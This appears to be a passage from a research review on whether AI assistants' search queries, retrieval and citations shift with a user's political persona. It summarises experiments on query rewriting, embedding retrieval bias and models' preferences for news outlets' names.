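Researchers have more control when they build the software around the model themselves. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) uses such a setup to test whether an agent cites different sources on political questions when its memory contains the user's party or preferred publisher. The question and the available search results stay constant, so personalization by the search engine can't explain any difference.

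### Personas in shopping searches

Profound, which helps brands track how they appear in AI answers, has published a study that combines persona cues with logged queries. The study covers clothing, furniture and credit cards, not politics. Profound also has a commercial interest in the result, since it advises brands to measure their visibility separately for each persona.

Over two weeks in August 2026, Profound collected 71,147 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each prompt was a sentence about the user's gender, age, income or occupation, such as "I am in my 30s," followed by a standard shopping question. Answers to the same persona shared 34 percent of their cited domains, compared with 20 percent for answers to different personas. Changing the persona therefore reduced the overlap by 14 percentage points beyond the variation between answers to the same persona. Profound gives no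 margin of error and does not define its measure of overlap, so the figure is hard to compare with academic results.

In the logs from ChatGPT and Claude, the models often turned the persona into search terms, adding words such as "luxury" for people with high incomes and "affordable" for people with low incomes. Clothing searches for people in their fifties were about 39 percentage points more likely to contain "women" than those for other age groups, although these prompts gave only the user's age.

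Some of the added words are more reasonable than others. Someone who mentions a low income before asking about clothes may well want cheaper ones, so adding "affordable" is arguably legitimate tailoring. A search for women's clothes doesn't help a man in his fifties. The political equivalent of that second case would be a model adding "voter suppression" to a plain question about turnout because the user had mentioned canvassing for progressive candidates. Profound's data make this more plausible, but income is much more obviously relevant to shopping than party is to a factual question about voter ID. No academic study appears to have logged a deployed assistant's queries while varying the user's politics.

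Profound's most detailed finding about sources concerns Gemini's answers to clothing questions. The share of citations that went to brands' own websites was 24 percentage points higher for high-income users than for low-income users, and the share that went to earned media (independent coverage such as news and reviews) was 17 points lower. Profound had no logged queries for Gemini, so it could not check whether the searches also differed by income.

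### Why a changed query does not prove the cause

A persona cue, such as the user's income, can change both the search query and the citations without one causing the other. Suppose a logged query contains "luxury" and the answer links to luxury brands. The query may have brought up those brands' pages, but the model also had the user's income when it chose its citations, so it might have picked the same pages after searching for "best clothing brands".

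A full list of results helps narrow this down. In the voter ID example, suppose the conservative's answer cites four pages, and three of them also appeared in the progressive's results but the model didn't cite them there. Since both users' searches returned those three pages, missing results can't directly explain why only one answer cited them. The model may have responded to the persona, but the pages may also have ranked lower for the progressive or appeared alongside stronger pages. The fourth page appeared only in the conservative's results, which could be due to the query or to ordinary variation in the search engine.

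Given exactly the same prompt, a model may search for "voter ID election integrity" in one run and "voter ID turnout study" in the next. Because this variation is random, comparing the citations from those runs is similar to an experiment that varies the query and holds the persona fixed. The comparison works best for a model that writes its query immediately, because a reasoning model might first conclude that the user distrusts mainstream newspapers, and that conclusion could affect both the query and the citations. The comparison also can't test a query that the model writes for only one persona.

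A swap test would show whether the slant comes from query rewriting or from generation. The researcher replays both users' saved queries from a neutral account, then gives the model each set of results under each persona cue.

Some developer interfaces make parts of this possible. Anthropic lets developers put search results into a prompt, including results saved from earlier queries. The text from its own search tool is encrypted, so a researcher would have to download the pages separately, and they may not match what Claude received. Gemini accepts specific web addresses, so both users can get the same pages. OpenAI's interface lets a researcher limit searches to as many as 100 websites. That would give both users the same choice of outlets, but different queries could still find different articles. OpenAI also has a setting that uses only cached or indexed pages, although the guide includes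 no guarantee that the index stays the same between runs.

Contracts may also restrict replay. An earlier set of Google's terms, *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, barred customers from caching or analyzing search-based answers and limited how they could store them. Researchers should check the current terms before they design a study that relies on saved results.

### Differences between the app and the developer interface

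Even a perfect trace from a developer interface may not show how the consumer app behaves. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, a study by researchers at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, compared the two using more than 24,000 answers, collected over five weeks, to questions about the news in German-speaking countries. As mentioned earlier, the web version favored established and licensed media.

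Some outlets made up a much larger share of references in the web version than in the developer interface. The Decoder reports that welt.de and bild.de, which it describes as conservative, made up about 13 percent of references in the web version but only 2 percent in the developer interface. Both belong to Axel Springer, a licensing partner of OpenAI. Welt.de was the most cited source in the web version but ranked 61st in the developer interface. Public broadcasters accounted for 34.6 percent of sources in the web version and 12.2 percent in the developer interface.

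The same change to a prompt also had different effects on the web and in the developer interface. When the researchers asked for a wider range of sources, ChatGPT listed 1.9 times as many sites as before on the web but only 1.4 times as many through the developer interface. A persona cue might likewise have a larger effect in one than in the other. If a model rarely finds welt.de through the developer interface, it has few chances to cite it more often to conservatives there.

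The reason for welt.de's prominence remains disputed. In May 2026, the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation put 675 news requests to five AI systems (Neuhann, *Blackbox KI-Sprachmodelle*). ChatGPT cited welt.de more often than the rest of its ten most cited sources combined. The think tank's researchers suspect that the licensing deal is responsible. OpenAI denies this and says that only usefulness and relevance determine which sources appear. A log of all search results would show where the preference arises, though not whether the deal caused it. The preference comes from the queries or the search engine if welt.de fills the results, and from the model that reads them if the results are varied and ChatGPT still keeps choosing welt.de.

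Jiang and colleagues tried to make OpenAI's developer interface resemble the website by using comparable models and turning off reasoning for GPT-5.5 to match its Instant version, but most of the pages that the website had cited were still missing. Ordinary variation between runs probably explains part of the shortfall. Repeating the runs on the website would show how many of the pages reappear when the interface stays the same.

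Recording the data that the website sends to the browser, as Jiang and colleagues did, avoids the mismatch because it captures the consumer product. But researchers can't supply their own search results on the website, and the provider can change the data format at any time. An auditor can instead measure the total gap between personas in both the app and the developer interface. If the personas' lean scores differ by 0.30 in the app and by a similar amount in the interface, a breakdown by stage from the interface is more likely to apply to the app. If the gap in the interface is only 0.05, its breakdown explains little of what app users see.

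## Retrieval experiments with a fixed document collection

A local index removes the variation in live search results, which can hide small effects of query wording. If two queries return different articles, the difference comes from their wording and how the retrieval method handles it. The researcher can also choose a collection with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles.

### Keyword and embedding retrieval

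BM25, the standard method of keyword retrieval, scores a document by the query words it contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, each further mention of a word adds less, and a long document needs more mentions to reach the same score. For the query "voter ID voter suppression", the fairly rare word "suppression" adds a lot to the score of any page that uses it. A page about closed polling places that never uses the word gains nothing for that part of the query, however relevant it is.

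Embedding retrieval can match texts that share no words. A neural network turns the query and each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the engine returns the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Developers train the network on queries paired with documents that answer them, so that texts on similar subjects end up with similar embeddings. The page about closed polling places can therefore rank highly for "voter suppression". But two texts may also have similar embeddings because they share a tone or a political outlook, and the developers don't choose which similarities the network learns.

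### Queries matched on story and frame

Tang, Deas and colleagues' *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) is the most direct test of how political wording affects retrieval. They used about 17,000 news articles from AllSides, which groups left, center and right coverage of the same story, and kept only groups with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles.

For each of 1,000 stories, GPT-5 mini listed the frames, or angles, in the center article, such as economics, fairness or security. For each frame, it then wrote one query that a progressive reader might type and one that a conservative reader might. This produced 3,723 pairs. One pair concerns the economics of a proposal to raise the US minimum wage to $10.10. The left-leaning query is about how the proposal would benefit low-income workers and reduce poverty "despite some job losses", while the right-leaning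 query is about the costs to employment and small businesses.

Tang and colleagues ran the queries through BM25, four embedding models with public weights and one embedding model from OpenAI, then calculated the lean score of the top ten results. They excluded the center article on which the queries were based. They kept a pair only if both queries retrieved at least one other article about the same story, which left between 1,416 and 2,663 pairs, depending on the method.

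With all six methods, right-leaning queries retrieved a more right-leaning set of articles than left-leaning queries did. The gap in lean score ranged from 0.023 to 0.045. With ten results, swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one moves the score by 0.2, so the gap is equivalent to about one swap in every four to nine pairs of queries. In the invented voter ID example, the gap between surfaced pages was 0.40, roughly 9 to 17 times as large.

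| Retrieval method | Paired queries, top ten | Reddit questions, top ten | Reddit questions, relevant articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.069 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.186 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.103 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.136 |
| BM25 | 0.043 | 0.009 | 0.195 |

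A gap this small would be very hard to detect on a live assistant. Detecting a gap of 0.03 would take about 2,800 runs per persona if lean scores varied as much as in the earlier sample-size calculation.

Matching the queries on frame probably makes the gap smaller than it would be in practice. Tang and colleagues matched them because a left-leaning person might otherwise ask about the fairness of a minimum wage and a right-leaning person about its economic costs. Matching isolates the effect of slanted wording, but an assistant that responds to a persona cue might change the frame too. For voter ID laws, "election integrity" and "voter suppression" are different frames, and searching for each could retrieve sets of articles that differ more than the results of two queries with the same frame. The test queries are also full sentences of about 140 characters, mostly details of the story. A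 partisan phrase might have more influence in a four-word query.

The Reddit questions in the table serve as a check using queries that people wrote themselves. Tang and colleagues collected post titles from r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives. Anyone can ask questions in either forum, so they used two language models to classify each writer's politics from the body of the post, and kept the 1,327 liberal and 1,225 conservative questions on which the models agreed. They also used two models to assess which retrieved articles were relevant.

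The gaps in the last column are several times larger than those for the paired queries, mostly because of how they are calculated. Only 40 percent of the Reddit result lists contained any relevant article, and those typically contained two. Swapping a left-leaning article for a right-leaning one moves the lean score by 1 in a list of two, compared with 0.2 in a list of ten. Gaps of 0.069 to 0.195 therefore again amount to roughly a tenth to a fifth of the effect of swapping one article. BM25 has the largest gap among relevant articles but no detectable gap across all ten results, because almost everything it returned for these questions was off topic.

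Because the two tests agree, the effect is less likely to be an artifact of GPT-5 mini's writing. But liberals and conservatives on Reddit also ask about different subjects, which could produce a gap even if the retrieval method did not respond to slanted wording.

### Vocabulary or meaning

To see whether partisan words alone explain the gap, Tang and colleagues scored each word by how much more often it appears in right-leaning queries than in left-leaning ones. They added up the scores of each query's words to measure how partisan its vocabulary was, then used a regression to estimate the gap that would remain between two queries with equally partisan vocabulary.

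After the adjustment, most of the gap remained for the paired queries. It was between 0.018 and 0.038, and statistically significant for all six methods. For the Reddit questions, the adjustment shrank the gaps of the five embedding models. The gap was no longer significant for BGE and Qwen3, but it was for the other three.

Tang and colleagues conclude that embedding models respond to the political identity in a query beyond its surface vocabulary. The BM25 result weakens that conclusion. BM25 matches only words, yet adjusting for vocabulary reduced its gap on the paired queries by just 0.005, from 0.043 to 0.038. The adjustment must therefore miss much of the effect of vocabulary, and it could miss some of it for the embedding models too. One reason is that it sums the slant of a query's words into a single total. It therefore treats a query with one strongly left-leaning word and one strongly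 right-leaning word like a query with only neutral words, although the two might retrieve different articles.

In a second analysis, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal numbers, on the query embeddings of the four public models. The probes distinguished left-leaning from right-leaning queries with an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of about 85 percent. To test whether the embeddings captured more than the individual words, the researchers compared these probes with probes given only the model's initial representation of each word, before the network combines the words into a sentence. Most layers added information about the query's lean, but most of BGE's did not.

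So the information is present in most of the models, but that doesn't show that it affects the ranking. Tang and colleagues call it only a prerequisite for such an effect. A stronger test would be to remove the political direction from the embeddings and check whether the gap disappears.

This distinction affects whether keeping partisan phrases out of search queries, one of the fixes mentioned earlier, would work. Replacing "voter suppression" with neutral words would give neutral results if only vocabulary mattered. But if embeddings also capture a political outlook from how a query is structured, a question with no partisan words could still slant the results.

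In the same paper, researchers added features of African American Language to 4,999 health questions. Every method then ranked the doctor's original answer lower, although the medical question had not changed. For questions people had written in this dialect themselves, translation into mainstream English helped only the weaker methods and did not close the gap. An assistant that rewrites a user's message in mainstream English may therefore not remove the disadvantage.

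### How often assistants write slanted queries

In the paired test, the prompt told GPT-5 mini to write as a left-leaning or right-leaning reader. An assistant answering a plain question gets no such instruction. The experiment therefore measures how a slanted query affects retrieval, but not how often assistants write one. Profound's shopping logs suggest that models turn personas into search terms, but there are no comparable logs for politics.

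The missing figure for how often a persona cue leads to queries this slanted could change the result a lot. If a cue did so on one question in five, and led to identical queries otherwise, the average gap in the lean score of retrieved articles would be only 0.005 to 0.009. Writing a dozen queries per answer would not multiply the gap, because the lean score is a share, and the total number of retrieved articles grows along with the number of slanted ones.

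### Rewriting and the surface features of documents

Retrieval methods also favor some documents for reasons unrelated to politics. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewriting the query reduces four such biases in six embedding-based methods. The methods tend to rank documents higher if they are short, repeat the query's exact words, give the answer early, or mention the subject many times.

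For each bias, the researchers used 200 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair contain the answer, but they differ in one feature. For example, one pair answers the question of which series "Lost Verizon" belongs to. One document is a single sentence that identifies it as an episode of *The Simpsons*, and the other adds the broadcast date and part of the plot. An unbiased method would not systematically score the shorter document higher.

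Having a language model rephrase the query seemed to work best. Averaged over all methods and biases, the t-statistic used to measure bias fell by 54 percent, from 8.72 to 4.02. A t-statistic divides the average difference between the two documents' scores by the uncertainty of that average, so it can fall because the preference weakens or because the scores become noisier. For example, if the average difference stays at 0.10 while its uncertainty rises from 0.01 to 0.025, the t-statistic drops from 10 to 4, even though the method favors the short document as much as before.

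Noise seems to explain much of the improvement. After rewriting, the scores depended slightly less on document length but more on the other three features. Their correlation with the position of the answer rose by 373 percent, from only 0.11.

The benefit almost disappeared in a harder test with 250 pairs of documents. In each pair, one document had all four attractive features but no answer, while the other contained the answer among unrelated text. The three methods for which the paper reports results ranked the document with the answer higher in 0, 0.8 and 2 percent of pairs with the original queries, and in 0, 0.8 and 3.6 percent with rewritten queries. Having a model write an imaginary answer and searching with that text instead raised the best result to 20 percent.

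None of these features is political, but they could produce a political lean. Suppose the right-leaning outlets in a collection publish shorter articles. A method that ranks short documents higher would then return more right-leaning articles to everyone. If the assistant also wrote long, detailed queries for one persona and brief ones for the other, the effect could be stronger for one of them, even if none of the queries contained partisan words.

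The results also illustrate the problem with measuring each stage separately. Goyal and colleagues tested another technique, Query2Doc, which adds a model-written passage to the original query. It cut the average bias of a retrieval method called DRAGON from 10.72 to 4.58 but raised that of another, CoCoDR, from 4.09 to 7.89. A researcher therefore can't measure Query2Doc's effect on one search engine and assume it applies to another. Similarly, when a persona cue changes the queries, the size of its effect on the retrieved documents depends on the search engine.

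### Conflicting leans in the collection, the retriever and the model

In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when they combined a retriever and a language model that each had a political lean. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) systems retrieve documents and give them to a model. The researchers asked six models 200 political questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer. The models answered first without documents and then with the single best match from a fixed collection. The researchers scored the choices from −1 (all liberal) to +1 (all conservative). The retrieved documents had an average lean of −0.43 on the same scale.

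| Model | Answers without documents | Answers with documents | Document lean that would balance the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | +0.53 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

Left-leaning documents made the answers of the two Llama models and Mistral less left-leaning. This was possible because the documents leaned left less strongly than the models did, and the models' answers shifted partway toward the documents' lean. Gemma 27B's answers were balanced to begin with and hardly changed when it was given the same documents.

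Kim and colleagues found the values in the last column by training 60 versions of the retriever to favor conservative documents to different degrees and testing 20 of them with each model. The lean of the answers rose roughly linearly with the lean of the documents, but the slope differed between models. Going by the table, when the documents shift, Llama 405B's answers shift almost as much, Mistral's about half as much and Gemma 27B's about a tenth as much. The effect of the same slanted query could therefore range from large to very small, depending on the assistant.

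The linear relationship also has limits. When the researchers changed the mix of liberal and conservative documents in the collection, the slant of the answers changed proportionally if they used the original retriever, but not if they used one they had skewed heavily toward conservative documents. The collection's effect therefore depends on which retriever is used, and the retriever's effect also varies by model.

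Kim and colleagues recommend skewing the retriever against the model's lean until the answers are balanced. That could make the citations more slanted. Balancing Mistral's answers requires documents with an average lean of +0.53, so a user who follows the links would find mostly conservative sources behind a balanced answer.

Other biases follow a similar pattern. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) varied the documents, the retriever and the model in tests of stereotypes about gender, age, race and religion. The slant of the documents mattered most. The choice of retriever mattered less, though BM25 tended to be more sensitive than embedding methods. Slanted documents had a much larger effect when the question's context left the answer open than when it determined the answer. A disputed question such as the effect of voter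 ID laws is closer to the first case.

### Partisan queries in ordinary search engines

Poudel and Weninger (2025), in *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, tested how adding a politician's name to a query affects commercial search results. They searched for 57 debate topics on Google News, Bing News and DuckDuckGo News, entering each topic alone, with "Trump" added and with "Biden" added. They ran the searches within ten hours in the fall of 2024 and rated the top 20 sources using MBFC's labels.

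Adding "Trump" to a query shifted the results toward left-leaning sources on all three engines, while adding "Biden" made no detectable difference. Poudel and Weninger suggest that the engines may be counteracting the slant of the query, or that outlets write more about politicians they oppose. The second explanation requires no special design by the engine, since a query containing "Trump" will find more articles from left-leaning outlets if those outlets publish more about him.

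This result doesn't contradict Tang and colleagues' finding, because a politician's name indicates a subject and not the searcher's opinion. But researchers can't infer which way the results lean from the apparent politics of a query. For example, an assistant might add "Trump" to a conservative's search and get more left-leaning sources. To know the direction, researchers have to run the query and score the sources it returns.

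Partisan queries can also affect snippets, the short text under each link. In *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) ran left- and right-leaning queries and compared the language of Google's snippets with that of the pages they linked to. The snippets were generally more partisan than the pages for both kinds of query. An assistant that used similar snippets to choose which pages to open would judge the pages to be more partisan than their full text is.

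### Accounts, browsing history and location

The other possible source of a difference in retrieval is the data the search engine has about the user. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, isolated this effect with a browser extension that 187 people installed after Donald Trump's inauguration. The extension sent each query from both a normal window and an incognito window, which does not use the person's cookies. Both searches ran at the same moment on the same computer, so timing and location could not explain a difference. People logged in to Google received more personalized results.

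More personalization does not necessarily produce more slant. In a companion paper, *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) scored websites by the politics of the people who shared them on Twitter. They found little evidence that Google confined users to sources they agreed with. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), from Robertson's group, compared what people saw with what they chose to read. According to Scimex's *Are Google Search algorithms creating an online 'echo chamber'*, Google did not disproportionately show users results that matched their politics, and people who read such sources had mostly sought them out.

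*Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (Matter, Hodler and Ladwig, 2022) used 150 automated users because real users differ in many ways besides their politics. Each automated user was assigned a political leaning (Democratic, Republican or neither) and a location in one of 25 US cities. For more than three months, the automated users visited websites and ran searches that fit their politics. They also all entered the same election-related queries every day.

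The results for any two users had an overlap of 0.58 on average, meaning they shared about six of eight sites. Google favored sites that a user had visited before, but the user's politics did not detectably affect the political lean of the results. The partisan sites in the browsing histories were apparently too obscure to reach the first page, and the familiar sites that did reach it were mostly popular and fairly centrist.

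Users in Democratic cities received more liberal results than users in Republican cities, whatever their own politics, mainly because Google showed users local outlets. A test with both personas in the same city would miss this effect.

### A curated collection compared with the open web

A developer could prevent much of this variation by letting the assistant search only a collection that editors have approved. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* tested that option for an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. Google's Gemini models answered the same 287 questions twice, once using about 670 articles by experts and once using web search.

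Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35 percent of the web answers they checked and in 6 percent of the curated ones. The two rates are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant but a curated article only as outdated. They marked most of the flagged web pages as untrustworthy, often because the pages were opinion pieces or came from partisan outlets.

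According to the reviewers, 48.5 percent of the answers based on the curated collection addressed the question, compared with 91.5 percent of the web answers. The curated articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and when they did not contain enough information, the model usually responded that they didn't. A closed collection doesn't eliminate slant, because the editors' choice of articles determines the slant for every user.

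Instructions to the model were a weak substitute. When the prompt included a list of trusted websites, 21 percent of citations went to those sites, compared with 12 percent without the list. An instruction to search evenly across political sides may have a similarly weak effect.

The service's web answers mostly cited Icelandic outlets with right-leaning audiences and never cited the public broadcaster RÚV. In the experiment with the list, which used the same model, questions and search tool, the cited outlets' audiences matched the population almost exactly, and RÚV received 50 citations both with and without the list. The two setups ran a few days apart and otherwise differed only in how the model reported its sources, as free text in the service and as a structured list in the experiment. Researchers who ask for a structured list because it is easier to process may therefore measure a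 different mix of sources from the one users see.

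## Citation experiments with the documents held fixed

The most direct way to study the reader is to skip query rewriting and retrieval. The researcher puts the same few documents into every prompt, asks the model to answer from them, and changes one thing, such as the outlet named beside an article, the order of the articles or the wording of the user's question. Any change in what the model cites, beyond the usual variation between runs, must then come from the reader.

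Most experiments of this kind test whether models prefer certain sources. Such a preference could explain why a conservative and a progressive would get different citations from the same documents only if it varied with the user.

### Fixed and persona-dependent preferences

Suppose a model receives one left-leaning and one right-leaning article and must cite one of them. It cites the left-leaning article 55 percent of the time, whether the user is progressive or conservative. Its lean score is −0.10 for both users, so the gap is zero. A second model cites the left-leaning article 70 percent of the time for the progressive and 40 percent of the time for the conservative. Its average is also 55 percent, but its lean scores are −0.40 and +0.20, a gap of 0.60. An experiment that never varies the user can't distinguish these two models.

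A reader's fixed preference can still change a gap that comes from the documents. In the voter ID example, the conservative's ten results included four right-leaning and three left-leaning pages, while the progressive's included two right-leaning and five left-leaning pages. A reader that cites pages in proportion to the list reproduces the whole gap of 0.40. A reader that never cites right-leaning outlets, and otherwise cites in proportion, produces scores of −0.50 and −0.625, about 0.13 apart. This preference makes the two users' citations more alike, but moves both sets further left.

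### Swapping the outlets' names

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested citations directly in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*. They collected 1,340 news events from 2024, each with one short passage from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, as rated by AllSides. GPT-4o wrote a neutral question for each event that both passages could answer. People checked 50 of the questions and judged the two passages equally relevant for 94 percent of them. Five models then answered every question with the passages in both orders, and were told to cite exactly one passage each time.

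In one example, passages from CNN Business and Fox Business both report that the US economy added 216,000 jobs in December. Llama 3.1 8B cited the CNN passage. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names and left the text unchanged, the model cited the original Fox passage, which now carried CNN's name.

Dai and colleagues report the left-leaning share of citations minus the right-leaning share. The table reverses the sign to give lean scores.

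| Model | Names shown | Names removed | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.03 |

In the last column, the score is based on the text, so a passage from Fox Business still counts as right-leaning when it is labeled CNN. Swapping the names reverses their effect and leaves the effect of the text unchanged. Half the difference between the first and last columns therefore estimates the effect of the names, and the average of the two columns estimates the effect of the text. For Llama, the names contribute 0.06 and the text 0.01. For GPT-4o, the names contribute 0.03 and the text 0.06, so the claim in the paper's title holds for four of the five models.

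All these preferences are small. GPT-4o cited the left-leaning passage about 55 percent of the time. The reported margins of error, about one or two percentage points, cover only variation across repeated runs of the same questions.

The models identify an outlet's political lean far more accurately from its name than from a passage of its text. GPT-4o classified outlets as left- or right-leaning with 99.8 percent accuracy from the name alone and 63.6 percent from the passage alone. Retrieval methods did not favor left-leaning sources to a comparable degree. When BM25 and five embedding methods ranked the same pairs of passages, their lean scores all fell within 0.03 of zero.

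In a similar test, reported in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a left, a center and a right article about each of 3,855 events from AllSides. Each model played a news editor and used journalistic standards to choose which article to publish. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between two of the articles, and balanced the order of the three.

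The models chose right-leaning articles less often than the others even when the outlets' names were hidden, and showing the names strengthened this preference in most of the larger models. When a right-leaning article carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, the models chose it more often. Smaller models generally had weaker preferences.

To measure the influence of names more precisely, Khan and colleagues wrote pairs of news stories with the same meaning and attached the names of 60 outlets, 20 for each political leaning. If names had no influence, every outlet would win half of its comparisons. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the standard deviation of the outlets' win rates was 18 percentage points, so an outlet one standard deviation above the average won about 68 percent of its comparisons and an outlet one standard deviation below won about 32 percent. Across the 12 models, the standard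 deviation ranged from 4 to 21 points.

The preferences were stronger when the researchers left out the stories and asked which of two outlets had higher standards. GPT-4.1 Mini's standard deviation rose to 29 points. Asking an assistant which outlets it trusts therefore overstates how much outlet names affect its choice between actual articles. The form of the name also matters. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons when it was given the full name, but in only 53 percent with the handle @apfactcheck. Two assistants built on the same model could cite different outlets just because their search tools label the results differently.

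### Instructions to be unbiased

Both groups tried telling the models to avoid bias. Dai and colleagues asked for unbiased answers and citations in one prompt, and in another told the model to first analyze each document for possible bias. In nearly all cases, the citations leaned further left with these instructions than without them. Khan and colleagues told the models to ignore preconceived notions about outlets and consider only article quality. This changed little, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

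One possible reason is that the models associate those outlets with less bias, so an instruction to avoid bias would further favor them. Neither study tested this explanation.

Models do respond when an instruction names something to look for. In a second experiment by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Nano chose between sellers of the same product on Amazon. It picked the cheapest seller 48 percent of the time without guidance and 70 percent when told to prioritize price. A user who asks for conservative sources would probably get more of them, while a developer who asks for neutrality may see no improvement. Better prompts might help, since *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automated search for prompts that reduced the influence of outlet names. However, those prompts were tested on judging an article's politics and summarizing news,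 not on choosing citations.

### Position and repetition

A model that tends to cite whichever document comes first can appear to prefer an outlet. If the right-leaning article always comes second, the citations will lean left even if the outlet has no effect on the model's choice. Presenting both orders cancels this out on average, but a strong position bias can still hide a source preference, because a model that always cites the first document will cite both outlets equally often.

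Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured both tendencies in 13 models with public weights. They used 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organizations, such as two birth dates for the same person. Each fact came from an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual. Invented sources have no political reputation, so the study covers types of source, not political lean.

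The researchers first measured how likely the model was to choose each answer when neither fact had a source, then added the sources and measured the change. For example, if the probability of one answer rises from 50 to 65 percent when a newspaper supports it and an individual supports the other, the newspaper has an advantage of 15 percentage points. This method subtracts any preference the model already had for an answer's position or for the answer itself.

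Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both kinds of individual. Newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers also had an advantage. Models with more position bias tended to have weaker source preferences, with a correlation of −0.4. Schuster and colleagues conclude that their estimates are conservative, because a source preference can change the answer only when it is stronger than the model's position bias.

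When a less credible source's claim appeared more than once, models could favor it over a claim from a source they otherwise preferred. Repetition could therefore contribute to citation slant, because partisan queries may return several pages that repeat the same claim. A model that prefers established newspapers might still adopt the claim of three partisan blogs if the conservative's search returned all three, even if the model did not respond to the conservative's politics. In a swap test, the resulting difference between users would follow the documents. The researchers' additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent while keeping at least 72.5 percent of the original source preferences.

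### Preferences among results from the model's own searches

Researchers can use documents from real searches instead of writing them or picking them by hand. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) let 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers, and then reused the lists of results. They compared items from different websites that met the same requirements of a request, according to a judge that could not see the items' sources. They also rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position.

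Every model preferred some websites to others in all three areas, and the preferred sites were largely the same across models. Among the four most common sites in each area, preferred sites had a median advantage of 15 percentage points over an average site, and disfavored sites had a median disadvantage of 18 points. These preferences could outweigh quality. When a preferred site's item met one requirement fewer than a disfavored site's, models that chose only one of the two chose the worse item a median of 68 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when the disfavored site had the worse item.

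Swapping the displayed sources confirmed that the names had an effect. The same item was more popular under a preferred site's name than under a disfavored one's, by 2.5 to 64.7 points depending on model and area. For research papers, the area closest to citation, the range was 8.8 to 21.4 points. Hiding the web address and the site's name weakened the preferences but did not remove them, and hiding the address alone produced most of the change. A test that deletes outlet names from the text but leaves the links would therefore miss much of the effect.

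Song and colleagues also tested three ways to reduce the preference:

- **Supplying missing information.** Models sometimes assumed that a preferred store was cheap when the listing had no price. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced choices of the preferred store by 2.8 to 28.3 points.
- **Correcting the assumption.** Telling the model that the website has no relation to the price changed its choices by at most 1.3 points. Telling it that the disfavored store is usually cheap reduced choices of the preferred one by 7.4 to 22.5 points.
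- **Balancing the training data.** Before training, three models chose Amazon over other stores in 54 to 63 percent of comparisons between equally suitable products. After training on 5,000 examples in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it 50 to 52 percent of the time.

The second method replaces one bias with another, and the developer has to know which source the model disfavors. The first method suggests that, for news, giving the model the full article could reduce its reliance on the outlet's name. A model that gets only a headline and two sentences may fill in the rest from the outlet's reputation.

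The training experiment is also relevant to the conjecture that models learn to cite outlets their users trust. The researchers invented several stores and trained models to prefer the better of two products. When one store had the better product in 80 percent of the training examples, the models later chose that store 70 to 75 percent of the time between equally good products. They had learned to use the store's name as a shortcut for quality. Training on user approval could teach models a similar shortcut for outlets. For the slant to differ between users, the model would also have to learn that conservatives and progressives approve of different outlets, and this experiment did not include different kinds of users.

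### Which experiments varied the user

| Study | What changed | Did the user change? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Outlet names | No | Article chosen for publication |
| Schuster and colleagues | Types of source, order, repetition | No | Answer chosen |
| Song and colleagues | Website names, position | No | Item chosen |
| Dai and colleagues | Outlet names, wording of the question | Only through the question | Passage cited |

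The first three studies provide no evidence of a persona-dependent preference. The fourth includes a partial test, an additional experiment in which Dai and colleagues simulated left-leaning and right-leaning users by having GPT-4o write each question from only one of the two passages. The models then answered from the same pair of passages as before.

Question wording had a much larger effect than the models' general preference for left-leaning sources. GPT-4o's lean score was −0.24 for questions written from the left-leaning passage and +0.07 for questions written from the right-leaning one. This gap of 0.31 is more than three times the model's lean on neutral questions. The table gives the gap for each model under the three treatments of outlet names.

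| Model | Names shown | Names removed | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
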